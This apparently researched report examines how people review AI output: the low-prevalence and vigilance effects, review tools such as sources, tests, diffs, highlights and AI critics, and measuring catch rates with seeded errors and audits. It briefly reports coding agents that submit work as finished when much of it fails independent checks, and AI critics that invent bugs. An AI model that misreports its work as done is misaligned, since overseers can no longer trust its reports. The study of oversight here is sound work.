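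Two changes seem to produce the effect. Cox (2026) explains in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that people who rarely find a target demand more evidence before reporting one and give up sooner when they have found nothing. Demanding more evidence is reasonable when errors are rare, as long as missing one is not too harmful. Giving up sooner is a separate problem, because a person who stops before reaching the error has no evidence to weigh.

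Some of the misses may come from pressing the wrong key. Fleck (2007) reported that people who had got used to answering "no" often pressed the key too quickly, knew at once that they had seen a target, and corrected the mistake if they could. However, in three later experiments with realistic X-rays of luggage, a chance to correct the last answer did not remove the effect. Letting reviewers undo their last click is easy and may correct a few errors, but probably not most of them.

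Other remedies have done little better. Wolfe's group tried seven, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms.

Having several people review each item doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students judged whether white blood cells in images were cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Taking the majority verdict of seven students on each image appeared to raise the miss rate.

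If each of three reviewers independently misses an error with probability m, the probability that a majority of them miss it is m²(3 − 2m).

| Each reviewer misses | A majority of three misses |
|---|---|
| 30% | 22% |
| 51.1% | 51.6% |
| 70% | 78% |

Voting strengthens whichever answer most people give. It helps when most reviewers would catch the error and hurts when most would miss it.

The effect also appears outside the laboratory. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a news report, describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of a set of cancers during normal clinical work. They missed only 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common among the cases they read.

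Whether people spot a target may depend on how rare that kind of target is, as well as on how rare targets are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players searching for 78 illegal items in a game spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice with the rarest items, which may account for some of the gap. An AI that is wrong in 5% of its outputs may confuse tonnes with kilograms in only one of every 2,000, and a reviewer who is used to its other mistakes may not look for that one.

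A reviewer also has to watch for faults that nobody has listed. In an experiment from *How did I miss that?*, people looked for a few specific objects and for anything in a broad category at the same time. When only a fifth of the targets came from the category, they missed 37.5% of those and 5% of the specific objects. The gap closed only when category targets were four times as common as specific ones. A reviewer who checks for known faults and for "anything else that looks wrong" has a similar double task, and probably does the second part less well.

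These experiments used pictures that people could search in seconds, and none used the output of a language model. Reviewing a page of text or code takes more reasoning. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, a third of the tasks had a silent defect and another third had a visible one, so errors were common. If rarity affects programmers as it affects people searching images, the same programmers would resolve fewer than 39% of silent defects at work, where most of the agent's code is right.

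Psychologists have also found the opposite effect: when clear examples of a target become rare, people sometimes start to count doubtful ones. This is the "concept change" in Cox's title. Cox studies how feedback affects which of the two effects occurs. A reviewer whose AI now makes few serious mistakes might miss them, or she might start to flag harmless wording as errors.

### Long sessions

During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on duty. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. He had observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their detection rate fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and it led to rules that limit how long people such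 as airport screeners may work without a break.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, looked for the same decline in real screening. They analysed the mammograms of more than a million women in England, which 360 experts had read at their own pace. The experts' rate of finding cancer did not fall as they read up to 200 women's mammograms without a 20-minute break. Reading 200 took most of them more than two hours.

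The share of women the experts recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% by the 200th woman, and the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. For part of the data, two experts had read the same batches in opposite orders, and both showed the pattern, so easier cases at the end of a session can't explain it. The experts had become more reluctant to flag, with no clear change in d′. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that this did no measurable harm because the experts began each session by recalling many women with only slight signs of cancer.

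A reviewer who starts with a stricter standard could miss real errors because of the same shift. In a Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, false recalls fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but the number of cancers found also fell by about 5%.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues doubt that laboratory results on vigilance apply to practice, because people in an experiment know that no patient will suffer if they miss something. Out of hundreds of vigilance studies, they found only four in real working conditions, and those four had mixed results. The low-prevalence effect has better clinical support, at least for mammograms, where specialists missed more of the same cancers in normal work than in a test.

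A radiologist can stay accurate through two hours of reading and still become less accurate late in a very long shift. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. The rate of major discrepancies between their first reports and the final ones was 2% in the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier in the shift. An analysis of 2.9 million examinations also found more major discrepancies late in shifts and on busier days.

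An analyst who checks emissions figures works more like the mammogram readers than like Mackworth's observers. She decides on every item and sets her own pace, so requiring a break every half hour might do little for her. A person who supervises a coding agent while it runs is closer to Mackworth's observers, since she has long stretches with nothing to do. Two of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they did something else while the agent worked, and one watched YouTube. They came back to a finished product and had missed any warning signs along the way.

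## Tools that make errors easier to find

Most of the programmers who missed a silent defect never examined the part of the task that went wrong. A tool can help by doing the step where a reviewer would otherwise stop. The table lists six common tools.

| Tool | What the reviewer sees | Step it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Source display | The passage or table cell behind each claim | Obtaining evidence |
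| Test or recomputation | A pass or a failure, or a total worked out again | Obtaining evidence and reading it |
| Change display | The words or lines that differ from an earlier version | Looking in the right place |
| Highlights | Marks on passages that are likely to be wrong | Looking in the right place |
| AI critic | A comment that names a specific fault | Suspecting a fault and finding it |
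| Second answer | Another answer, and where it differs from the first | Suspecting a fault |

With any of the six tools, a reviewer may also miss an error because the tool left it unmarked, or change a correct passage because the tool marked it. Researchers have measured missed errors more often than they have measured false flags.

### Explanations that let the reviewer check

Many AI systems explain their answers. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, so an account of how the AI reached the answer is not enough.

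Highlighting text helps readers check some AI answers more than others. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. In another example, an AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, so the reader still has to read the whole review to check the AI's judgment.

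An explanation can describe the AI's reasoning accurately and still not help the reader check its answer. The weights in a large statistical model, for example, are a true account of how it decides, but nobody can use them to check any particular decision. Fok and Weld add that an argument the AI made up after deciding can be useful if the reader can check it.

Finding a flaw in an AI's explanation often doesn't show that its answer is wrong. For example, if an AI says a maze has a way out and highlights a route that crosses a wall, the route is wrong, but the maze may still have a way out. A reviewer who rejects a correct answer because the AI gave a bad reason for it has overcorrected. An AI can also give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, which makes the answer more convincing.

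Fok and Weld tested their argument against 29 comparisons from published experiments. They checked whether people who received AI advice with explanations did better than both the AI alone and people working without it.

| | Comparisons | People with explained advice beat both |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation let people verify the answer | 5 | 5 |
| Explanation did not | 24 | 3 |

In the three exceptions, people did as well with only the AI's recommendation and confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing.

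The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, and some of their classifications are debatable. For example, they counted a written rationale for questions about long documents as unverifiable in one experiment, but an interactive rationale for a similar task as verifiable in another. The maze experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers varied how easy the AI's route was to check. People accepted fewer wrong exits when checking was easier.

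In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts in AI output with help from another AI. They over-relied on this assistant when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict. They trusted it more appropriately when they saw only its search results and evidence. Withholding the verdict may have helped as much as showing the evidence, since people had no conclusion to defer to.

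### The source beside each claim

Suppose an AI-written brief states that a company's Scope 3 emissions were 869 tonnes in 2020. That is the 2019 figure, and the correct figure for 2020 is 533 tonnes. In plain text, nothing about the brief's sentence looks wrong. To check it, the analyst has to open the company's report, find the table, and find the right row and column. If this takes three minutes per figure, a brief with 20 figures takes an hour to check.

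Now suppose the software shows her this beside the sentence, with the cell the AI used in bold:

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 3 (tonnes) | **869** | 533 |

She can see the mistake in about ten seconds and check all 20 figures in a little over three minutes. A source display can also reduce false flags when the AI is right. If the brief had correctly given 533, an analyst who remembered the previous year's figure might have doubted a fall of almost 40% and flagged it, but checking the table would settle her doubt.

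Reviewers need to see the headings as well as the number. If the software showed only the cell containing 869, the figure in the brief would match its source exactly, and the error would be more convincing.

Even with the headings, the analyst could still miss these errors:

- A footnote elsewhere in the report says that the table leaves out a subsidiary.
- The company corrected the 2020 figure in a later edition.
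- The brief credits the fall to cleaner suppliers, but the table gives no cause.
- The brief leaves out a change in how the company counts emissions. There is no sentence about it, so there is nothing to show a source for.

She would have to read more of the report to find them, and after confirming 20 figures in three minutes she may see no need to.

There is some evidence that sources reduce both kinds of error. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations raised people's trust in both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources encouraged people to rely on right answers and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones.

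Welzel and Vincent also warn that an AI can invent its sources. A made-up reference looks real until somebody tries to open it. Software can prevent invented references by recording which document it retrieved and linking to that, instead of having the model write the reference. The cited passage will then exist, though it may not support the claim.

### Tests and recomputation

A test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. Recomputation checks figures in a similar way. In the emissions brief, the software could add up the three scopes and compare the sum with the stated total. If the AI had taken only its Scope 3 figure from the wrong year, the sum would exceed the stated total by 336 tonnes. But if it had copied the whole 2019 column, including the total, the figures would add up and the check would not detect the error.

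Tests are valuable because work that an AI reports as finished is often incorrect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives results from 1,750 attempts by four models at 50 tasks. One model submitted work every time, but only 44% of its attempts passed an independent check.

A pass covers only what the test examined, so a silent defect can get through, as in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

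A failed test can also mislead, because the test itself may be wrong. A programmer who believed the faulty assertion that Kaufman and Murali describe would try to fix code that already works.

How often this happens depends partly on how good the code is. Suppose 60% of faulty functions fail the tests, and 2% of correct ones fail by mistake.

| Per 1,000 functions | 10% faulty | 1% faulty |
|---|---|---|
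| Faulty functions that fail | 60 | 6 |
| Correct functions that fail | 18 | 20 |
| Faulty functions that pass | 40 | 4 |

With the better AI, more than three-quarters of the failures come from bad tests. A programmer who learned to change the code whenever a test failed would now make mostly unnecessary changes, and might break something.

### Displays of what changed

A diff is a display that marks the words or lines that differ from an earlier version. Suppose the analyst asks an AI to shorten a brief she has already checked, and it also changes 533 to 869. She could easily miss this if she read only the new version, but the diff would mark the number. It would also show her which paragraphs had stayed the same, so she would have less reason to recheck or rewrite them. A colleague could use the same diff to see how much the analyst had changed herself and judge whether those changes were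 needed.

A change can also make unmarked text wrong. If the AI rewrites the brief's opening to say that it covers the whole company instead of only the European business, every figure below may now be wrong even though none has changed. Text that an AI writes from scratch has no earlier version to compare it with.

Jarmak describes a reviewer who has a short diff and passing tests but may not have seen the riskiest decisions. The scenario is realistic, but it doesn't measure how much diffs reduce misses or false flags.

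### Highlights on doubtful passages

Highlights direct the reviewer's attention within a text, so their usefulness depends on the rule that places them. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two rules for highlighting code.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The simplest way to flag possible errors is to mark tokens the model gave a low probability. But a low probability may only mean that the model had many good options, as when it names a new variable.

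As an alternative, the researchers marked the tokens that programmers were likely to edit. To identify them, they had nine programmers correct the AI's code, six per task, and marked every token that at least four of the six had changed. Thirty other programmers then did three tasks each, one without highlights and one with each kind of highlight. They had ten minutes per task, and the AI's code always contained faults.

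| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Marked tokens that people changed | – | 26% | 65% |

Marking improbable tokens had no measurable benefit. People changed 26% of these tokens when they were marked and 23% of the same tokens when they weren't. One programmer ignored the marks because there were so many.

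People who saw highlights on the tokens likely to need editing changed 65% of those tokens, compared with 47% when the same tokens were unmarked. They were also faster than people who saw improbable tokens highlighted, but it is less certain that they were faster than people who saw no highlights. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

These highlights were close to a best case, because they came from people who had already corrected the same code. A working tool would have to predict edits from past work on other code. The experiment also counted every change, needed or not, so it can't show what happened to false flags.

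In *QE4PE* (2025), a more recent study, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues had 24 professional translators correct machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. The translators for each language were split into four groups of three. One group worked without highlights. The other three saw possible errors highlighted, based on either the translation model's own uncertainty, a separate model trained to find errors, or the words that other translators had agreed on changing. The researchers planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed statements and altered numbers.

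Translators who saw highlights corrected 16–20% more of the planted errors, but the effect on how much text they changed overall differed by language. Italian translators changed about 5% of the text without highlights and 12–16% with them, while Dutch translators changed 14% without highlights and 9–11% with them. Each group had only three people, so personal habits may account for much of this difference.

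Other professionals then scored part of the work and found mostly small differences in overall quality between the groups. The Italian translators made fewer errors with the highlights based on human edits, but with the other two kinds, much of their extra editing may have been unnecessary. A tool can therefore both reduce missed errors and increase unnecessary changes.

The translators mostly thought the highlights had not helped them find errors, although their corrections of the planted errors suggest otherwise. Some called the highlights distracting because they often fell on text that was fine.

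### AI critics

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on code written by ChatGPT. Each comment quotes a passage and describes what is wrong with it.

To train the critic model, the researchers had contractors put subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code and rated whether each critique caught the bug, invented others or raised trivial complaints. The researchers trained another model to predict these ratings and used it to train the critic.

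CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For errors that ChatGPT had made on its own, evaluators preferred an AI critique to a human one 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did.

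For each piece of code, the software wrote 28 candidate critiques and gave each a predicted quality score, plus a bonus for every passage the critique commented on. It then chose the critique with the highest total. The researchers could adjust the size of the bonus. A larger bonus led to longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. Changing the bonus works much like changing a reviewer's criterion for flagging a bug.

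Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to, wrote critiques about as thorough as CriticGPT's own but with fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. Their critiques were more thorough than those of contractors working alone, but contained more false complaints. The contractors using CriticGPT often deleted its comments but less often added their own.

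In another test, the researchers ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor read the answer and the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the answers first rated flawless.

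The comparison may overstate how good the critic is. The critic selected the answers that people looked at in the first group, and a persuasive critique can lower the rating of a sound answer. People also saw no serious fault in the other 76% of the answers, so they had to read about four critiques to find one that mattered.

The main tests used only code with known bugs, so they can show how many false complaints people make about faulty code but not how often people using a critic reject working code.

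Later studies have often measured only the AI critics, not the people who use them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30, but Litvak did not count the systems' false complaints.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel judged the flags that AI systems raised on clean copies of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. But when leading systems flagged mathematics, 30% of the flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of their more general criticisms. A reader who knows this can be more skeptical of flags about equations than of other flags.

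These percentages are shares of the flags, so they can rise while the number of false flags falls. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 more structured instructions, its false flags on the machine learning papers fell from 12 to 9. Its total flags fell by a larger proportion, from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%.

Language models that review code have had mixed results. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT-4 suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as human reviewers did on the same 240 pieces of work, but found only 10% of the problems the humans had reported. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models systematically overcorrect when they judge whether code meets its requirements, and links their biases to prompts that ask for explanations and fixes. This is a problem for human reviewers,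 who can check a specific explanation more easily than a verdict alone.

Tools can limit the harm from false complaints by making them quick to dismiss. *PremiseCheck* (2026) describes a tool that looks for factual errors in peer reviewers' comments. The tool identifies the exact premise that seems false, such as a reviewer's assumption that a paper never sums up its findings. An editor can then look for the summary and decide whether the tool is right.

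About 4.8% of the comments in the data contained a factual error. In a simulation, an editor who read the three comments on each paper that the tool ranked most suspicious found an error in 40% of the papers that had one. The figure was 29% when an AI judged each comment as a whole. Only about 10–14% of the tool's flags were right, which is two or three times the rate for random flags. The editor would dismiss most of the tool's flags, so it saves effort only if looking up a premise takes very little time.

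### Independent second answers

A second AI can also do the same task without seeing the first one's answer, and the reviewer then looks at the places where the two differ. This helps only if the two AIs make different mistakes. Suppose two AIs each extract the same 1,000 figures and get 100 wrong. The table shows what happens if some of their mistakes are identical and they never make different mistakes on the same figure.

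| Mistakes in common | Disagreements | First AI's errors among them | First AI's errors they agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 20 | 10 | 90 |

In every row, the first AI is wrong in half of the disagreements and right in the other half, where a reviewer who sided with the second AI without checking would overcorrect. Because this split is the same in every row, the disagreements look equally useful throughout, and the reviewer can't tell from them how many errors the two AIs agree on.

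Litvak found that AI systems miss some of the same errors, but not all. Together, the systems found 93 of the 100 planted errors, 22 more than the best system alone. But anyone who combines their comments also gets all of their false complaints.

The seven errors that no system found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A second answer may help people find omissions in other kinds of work. If two AIs write a brief from the same company reports and only one mentions a change in how the company counts emissions, an analyst can see that the other left it out.

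The second answer can also come from a person. Jain and colleagues had people and an AI rate the same facts, then used the AI's confidence to combine their ratings. The combined ratings were better than either set alone. Shi and colleagues did not get the same improvement from similar signals, so whether the method works may depend on the task.

Sometimes the second AI changes the first one's work instead of only comparing answers. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) sets a good standard for evaluating these changes. It measures whether the final program is more correct than the draft, and separately counts the faults the second AI repaired and the working code it broke.

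A reviewer who reads the AI's answers before forming her own view may adopt one of them, as many people did when they saw several candidate answers. An interface that shows only where two answers disagree, without the arguments for each, would show her where to check and give her less of the AI's reasoning to defer to.

### What the tools leave unmarked

A tool that marks some errors can lead reviewers to neglect the rest. Suppose a reviewer catches 50% of errors without help. With a tool, she catches 90% of the errors it marks but only 20% of the others, because she no longer searches for them as carefully. If the tool marks a share s of all errors, her catch rate is

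0.9s + 0.2(1 − s)

A reviewer catches 62% of the errors if the tool marks 60% of them, but 41% if it marks 30%. The tool has to mark more than 43% of the errors for her to do better with it than without it.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how starting from an AI review affects programmers' own reviews. Twenty-nine professional developers carried out 72 reviews of short programs containing 48 planted faults in total. They worked from scratch for a third of the reviews, and for another third they started from a ChatGPT review that already listed 42% of the planted faults on average. The final reviews in both groups reported a median of 50% of the faults.

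The developers kept 89% of the problems that ChatGPT had listed, but found few of the planted faults that it had missed. Tufano and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's review had drawn the developers' attention away from other parts of the code.

Another possible explanation is that ChatGPT found mostly the faults that people would have found anyway. If so, developers who searched as carefully as ever would still have ended up at about 50%. But the locations of the developers' comments favour the researchers' view. Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported more problems per review than those who worked from scratch, but commented on fewer different lines in total (371 compared with 484). A more direct test would compare how often the two groups found the faults that ChatGPT had missed.

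ChatGPT's review also added work. Developers who used it reported an average of 11.8 problems, compared with 7.7 for those without it, but the extra problems tended to be less serious than the planted faults. The researchers measured how serious the problems were but didn't check whether they were real, so we can't tell how many were false alarms. The developers didn't save time either. Even in the final third of the reviews, where they started from a list of every planted fault, they took about as long as they would have without help, because they still had to check each comment.

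The evidence on highlights is less clear. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiment, highlighting likely edits seems to have drawn attention to the marked code without taking it from the rest. With these highlights, people left 87% of the unmarked tokens alone. Without highlights, they left 79% of all tokens alone, but that figure includes the faulty tokens that the highlights would have marked. The published averages imply that they left about 87% of the other tokens alone.

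In one of the three tasks, people could still neglect an error that wasn't highlighted. The highlights marked a single stray "0", and deleting it made the code pass every test, but the code still failed on one unusual input. Three of the nine people with these highlights submitted that version, about the same share as in the other groups. But those three took 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 minutes for people who made the same mistake without highlights and 9.1 minutes for those who made it with improbable tokens highlighted.

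Translators' edits to unmarked text can also be worked out from Sarti and colleagues' figures. The ranges cover the three kinds of highlight.

| Share of unmarked text that translators changed | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 11–12% | 6–8% |
| Italian | 3–4% | 8–14% |

The first column covers the same text as the second, but its translators saw no highlights. The Dutch figures are consistent with the worry that people overlook what a tool leaves unmarked, but they could equally mean that the highlights discouraged unnecessary edits. Planted errors in unmarked text would show which explanation is right, but the highlights marked most of the 13 planted errors, and one kind of highlight marked them all.

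An employer can also keep reviewing work that the tool has not flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for an American food assistance programme. If staff review only the flagged cases, the number of jurisdictions that meet their accuracy target falls from 21 to 17 when the assumed share of detectable errors that the AI flags drops from 100% to 60%. If staff also give the other cases an ordinary review, the number falls from 27 to 25. These figures depend on assumed rates, including a fixed rate at which staff correct flagged errors, and don't account for staff checking a case less carefully because the AI didn't flag it.

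Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the developer has submitted her own. She would then search the whole program before knowing where the AI found faults, and could still add anything she missed after seeing its review. But each review would take her longer, and she might not like working this way. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at a Swedish company tried an AI review that appeared at the start and an assistant they could question when they wanted. They generally preferred the review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference is weak evidence about which arrangement catches more errors, since when the AI was wrong, people in the meal experiment tended to do worse with the designs they liked.

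## Testing and organising a review process

To find out which way of reviewing catches more errors, an organisation has to measure how many each one catches. The override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject or change, is the easiest figure to take from a log, but it does not show whether reviewers catch errors.

### Why the override rate is not enough

Suppose three reviewers each check 1,000 outputs and override 50 of them, a rate of 5%.

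| | Wrong outputs | Errors caught | Correct outputs changed | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer, accurate AI | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewer who flags at random, accurate AI | 50 | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | 47 or 48 |
| Inattentive reviewer, poor AI | 200 | 40 | 10 | 160 |

If q is the share of outputs that are wrong, then

override rate = q × catch rate + (1 − q) × false-flag rate

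The log gives only the left-hand side, and many combinations of the three quantities on the right produce the same 5%.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, mentions an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The auditors found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have agreed with a good system or stopped judging for themselves.

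When reviewers rarely override AI output, it may also be because they lack the power to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could change the category, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or forbade it.

The override rate still has some use. If an organisation assigns outputs to reviewers at random and one reviewer overrides 2% while another overrides 15%, they are working to different standards. Someone has to know the correct answers to find out which of them is right.

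### Seeding errors step by step

An organisation can learn how often its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in the AI output. These work best when they resemble mistakes the AI has actually made, in roughly the same proportions. For emissions figures, the planted errors might include values from the wrong year and totals that leave out a subsidiary.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes how to build test cases. An expert verifies a case, then makes a copy with exactly one fact changed. If the length or tone changed as well, a reviewer might react to that instead of the error. Each reviewer should see only one of the two versions.

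The organisation then mixes the seeded errors with outputs it knows to be correct and inserts both into ordinary work at unpredictable times. Without the correct ones, a reviewer who flagged everything would get a perfect score. Someone also has to keep a list of the seeded errors and remove any that reviewers miss before the work goes out.

The scorer should record the catch rate, the false-flag rate and the share of flagged errors that the reviewer repaired properly. Lavinda's small pilot, which tested ChatGPT on chemistry results, shows why the third score is needed. In one case, ChatGPT eventually flagged a wrong unit but kept a conclusion that was true only with that unit.

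Finally, auditors check random samples of real work, both accepted and changed. Suppose reviewers accept 9,000 of 10,000 outputs and change 1,000. Auditors who don't know what the reviewers decided examine the AI's original version of 300 accepted outputs and find 12 wrong. They also examine 100 of the changed outputs and find that the AI's version was wrong in 40. Scaled up, these samples give:

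| | AI was wrong | AI was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 360 | 8,640 |
| Changed | 400 | 600 |

The reviewers caught about 400 of 760 natural errors, or 53%, and changed about 6.5% of the correct outputs. If the same reviewers caught 70% of the seeded errors, the seeded errors were probably too easy to spot, unless the gap is due to chance. The auditors need more time or better sources than the reviewers had, because any error the auditors miss makes the reviewers look better than they are.

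### How many seeded errors and audits

If reviewers catch 35 of 50 seeded errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 81%. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many seeded errors. If they catch 140 of 200, the interval runs from 63% to 76%.

A test with 50 seeded errors can show that reviewers miss a great deal, but it is far too small to show that a new tool has raised the catch rate from 70% to 78%. An organisation would need about 470 seeded errors with the tool and 470 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. Catch rates for separate kinds of error are also very uncertain in a small test. If the 50 errors were split evenly among five kinds and reviewers caught 7 of the 10 errors of one kind, the 95% confidence interval for that catch rate would run from 40% to 89%.

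Audits have the same limits. In the example above, the uncertainty in the sample of accepted work alone means the natural catch rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 66%. This range overlaps with the interval for the seeded errors, so the organisation should audit more work before it replaces the seeded errors.

An audit can find no errors even when some accepted outputs are wrong. If a share p of accepted outputs is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly audited outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a p of roughly 3/n, the 95% upper limit on the error rate. If 300 randomly audited outputs contain no errors, the organisation can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of accepted outputs are wrong. Among 9,000 accepted outputs, that still allows for up to 90 errors.

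### Projected threats at airports

Airports have tested baggage screeners with seeded errors for many years. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software put it there. If it did, she inspects the bag again without the added image. The US Transportation Security Administration uses the results to evaluate individual officers and plan their training, according to its *Threat Image Projection*.

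*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed 1.2 million projected threats that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. Chance affects each screener's score because some projected threats are easier than others. The researchers therefore calculated the scores' reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores between screeners that reflects real differences in ability.

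In the periods when screeners caught fewer than 90% of the threats, reaching a reliability of 0.7 took about 100 threats per screener. That reliability is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, experts recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 threats, and reaching 0.9 took 481. If the same numbers held in an office that seeded one error a week for each reviewer, reaching 0.8 would take about four years.

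Scores also became less informative as screeners improved, because when nearly all screeners missed very few threats, the remaining differences between their scores were mostly due to chance. The number of threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last.

Buser and colleagues tested whether the scores predicted real performance by comparing them with the results of about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of these items. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of catching the item. But screeners caught a larger share of projected threats than of real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean a screener would catch 90% of real threats. Buser and colleagues conclude that the scores are good for comparing people and periods but can't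 replace covert tests.

The airport's system did not measure false alarms, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid. An office that copied it exactly would learn its reviewers' catch rate but not how much correct work they flag.

### Objections to seeded errors

Seeded errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, though one study of baggage screening found only a small effect. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 83 screeners a set of 600 X-ray images, both with and without a projected threat. The threat looked artificial in about one image in six, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle while the laptop and belt beside it lined up with the tray. The researchers estimate that this raised the overall detection rate by about one percentage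 point.

The surroundings made a much larger difference. When the researchers left out images of bags with little in them, the detection rate fell by about 10 points. A smuggler would presumably choose a cluttered bag. Similarly, a wrong figure in a three-row table is a poor test for reviewers whose AI makes most of its mistakes in the footnotes of long reports. Litvak planted 100 errors in psychology papers, but acknowledges that nobody knows how closely they resemble the errors in real papers.

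Reviewers may also learn to recognise the seeded errors. In Buser and colleagues' study, each type of X-ray machine used about 1,000 stored threats, and the airport replaced at least 10% of them each year. The screeners' detection rate rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the stored threats. An office can reduce this problem by retiring errors that everybody catches and adding new ones from its audits. It can also ask people who have no access to the sources to pick out the seeded errors by style alone. If they do better than chance, reviewers can probably recognise the errors by style too.

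Seeding also makes errors more common, and people tend to find a larger share of what they see often. If an AI is wrong in 1% of its outputs and the organisation makes another 3% wrong, reviewers meet four times as many errors as before. Airports do this partly to keep screeners alert. However, the catch rate measured during seeding may fall if the organisation stops seeding after a month. Steady seeding avoids this problem, but reviewers then spend time on invented errors and may flag more correct work.

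Buser and colleagues warn that, with instant feedback, a screener who learns that the software added nothing to a bag may wrongly assume the bag is safe. Text reviewers could make the same mistake, so it may be better to give them feedback at the end of the day.

### How much people can review

The share of errors a reviewer catches depends on her workload. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, report on a 2026 panel discussion with people from companies that use generative AI. In their account, the drafter of a document used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and AI has roughly reversed these shares. An employee can now produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, even on an unfamiliar subject, and an expert then spends hours correcting it. If drafting takes half an hour and review takes three hours, one employee can keep six experts busy.

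Panellists said that overloaded reviewers sometimes have to "let it go". Tate and Yang add that when experts burn out and leave, their replacements may be junior staff who trust the AI more and approve its work faster. A manager could mistake the faster approvals and fewer overrides for progress. These are the impressions of one panel, not measurements.

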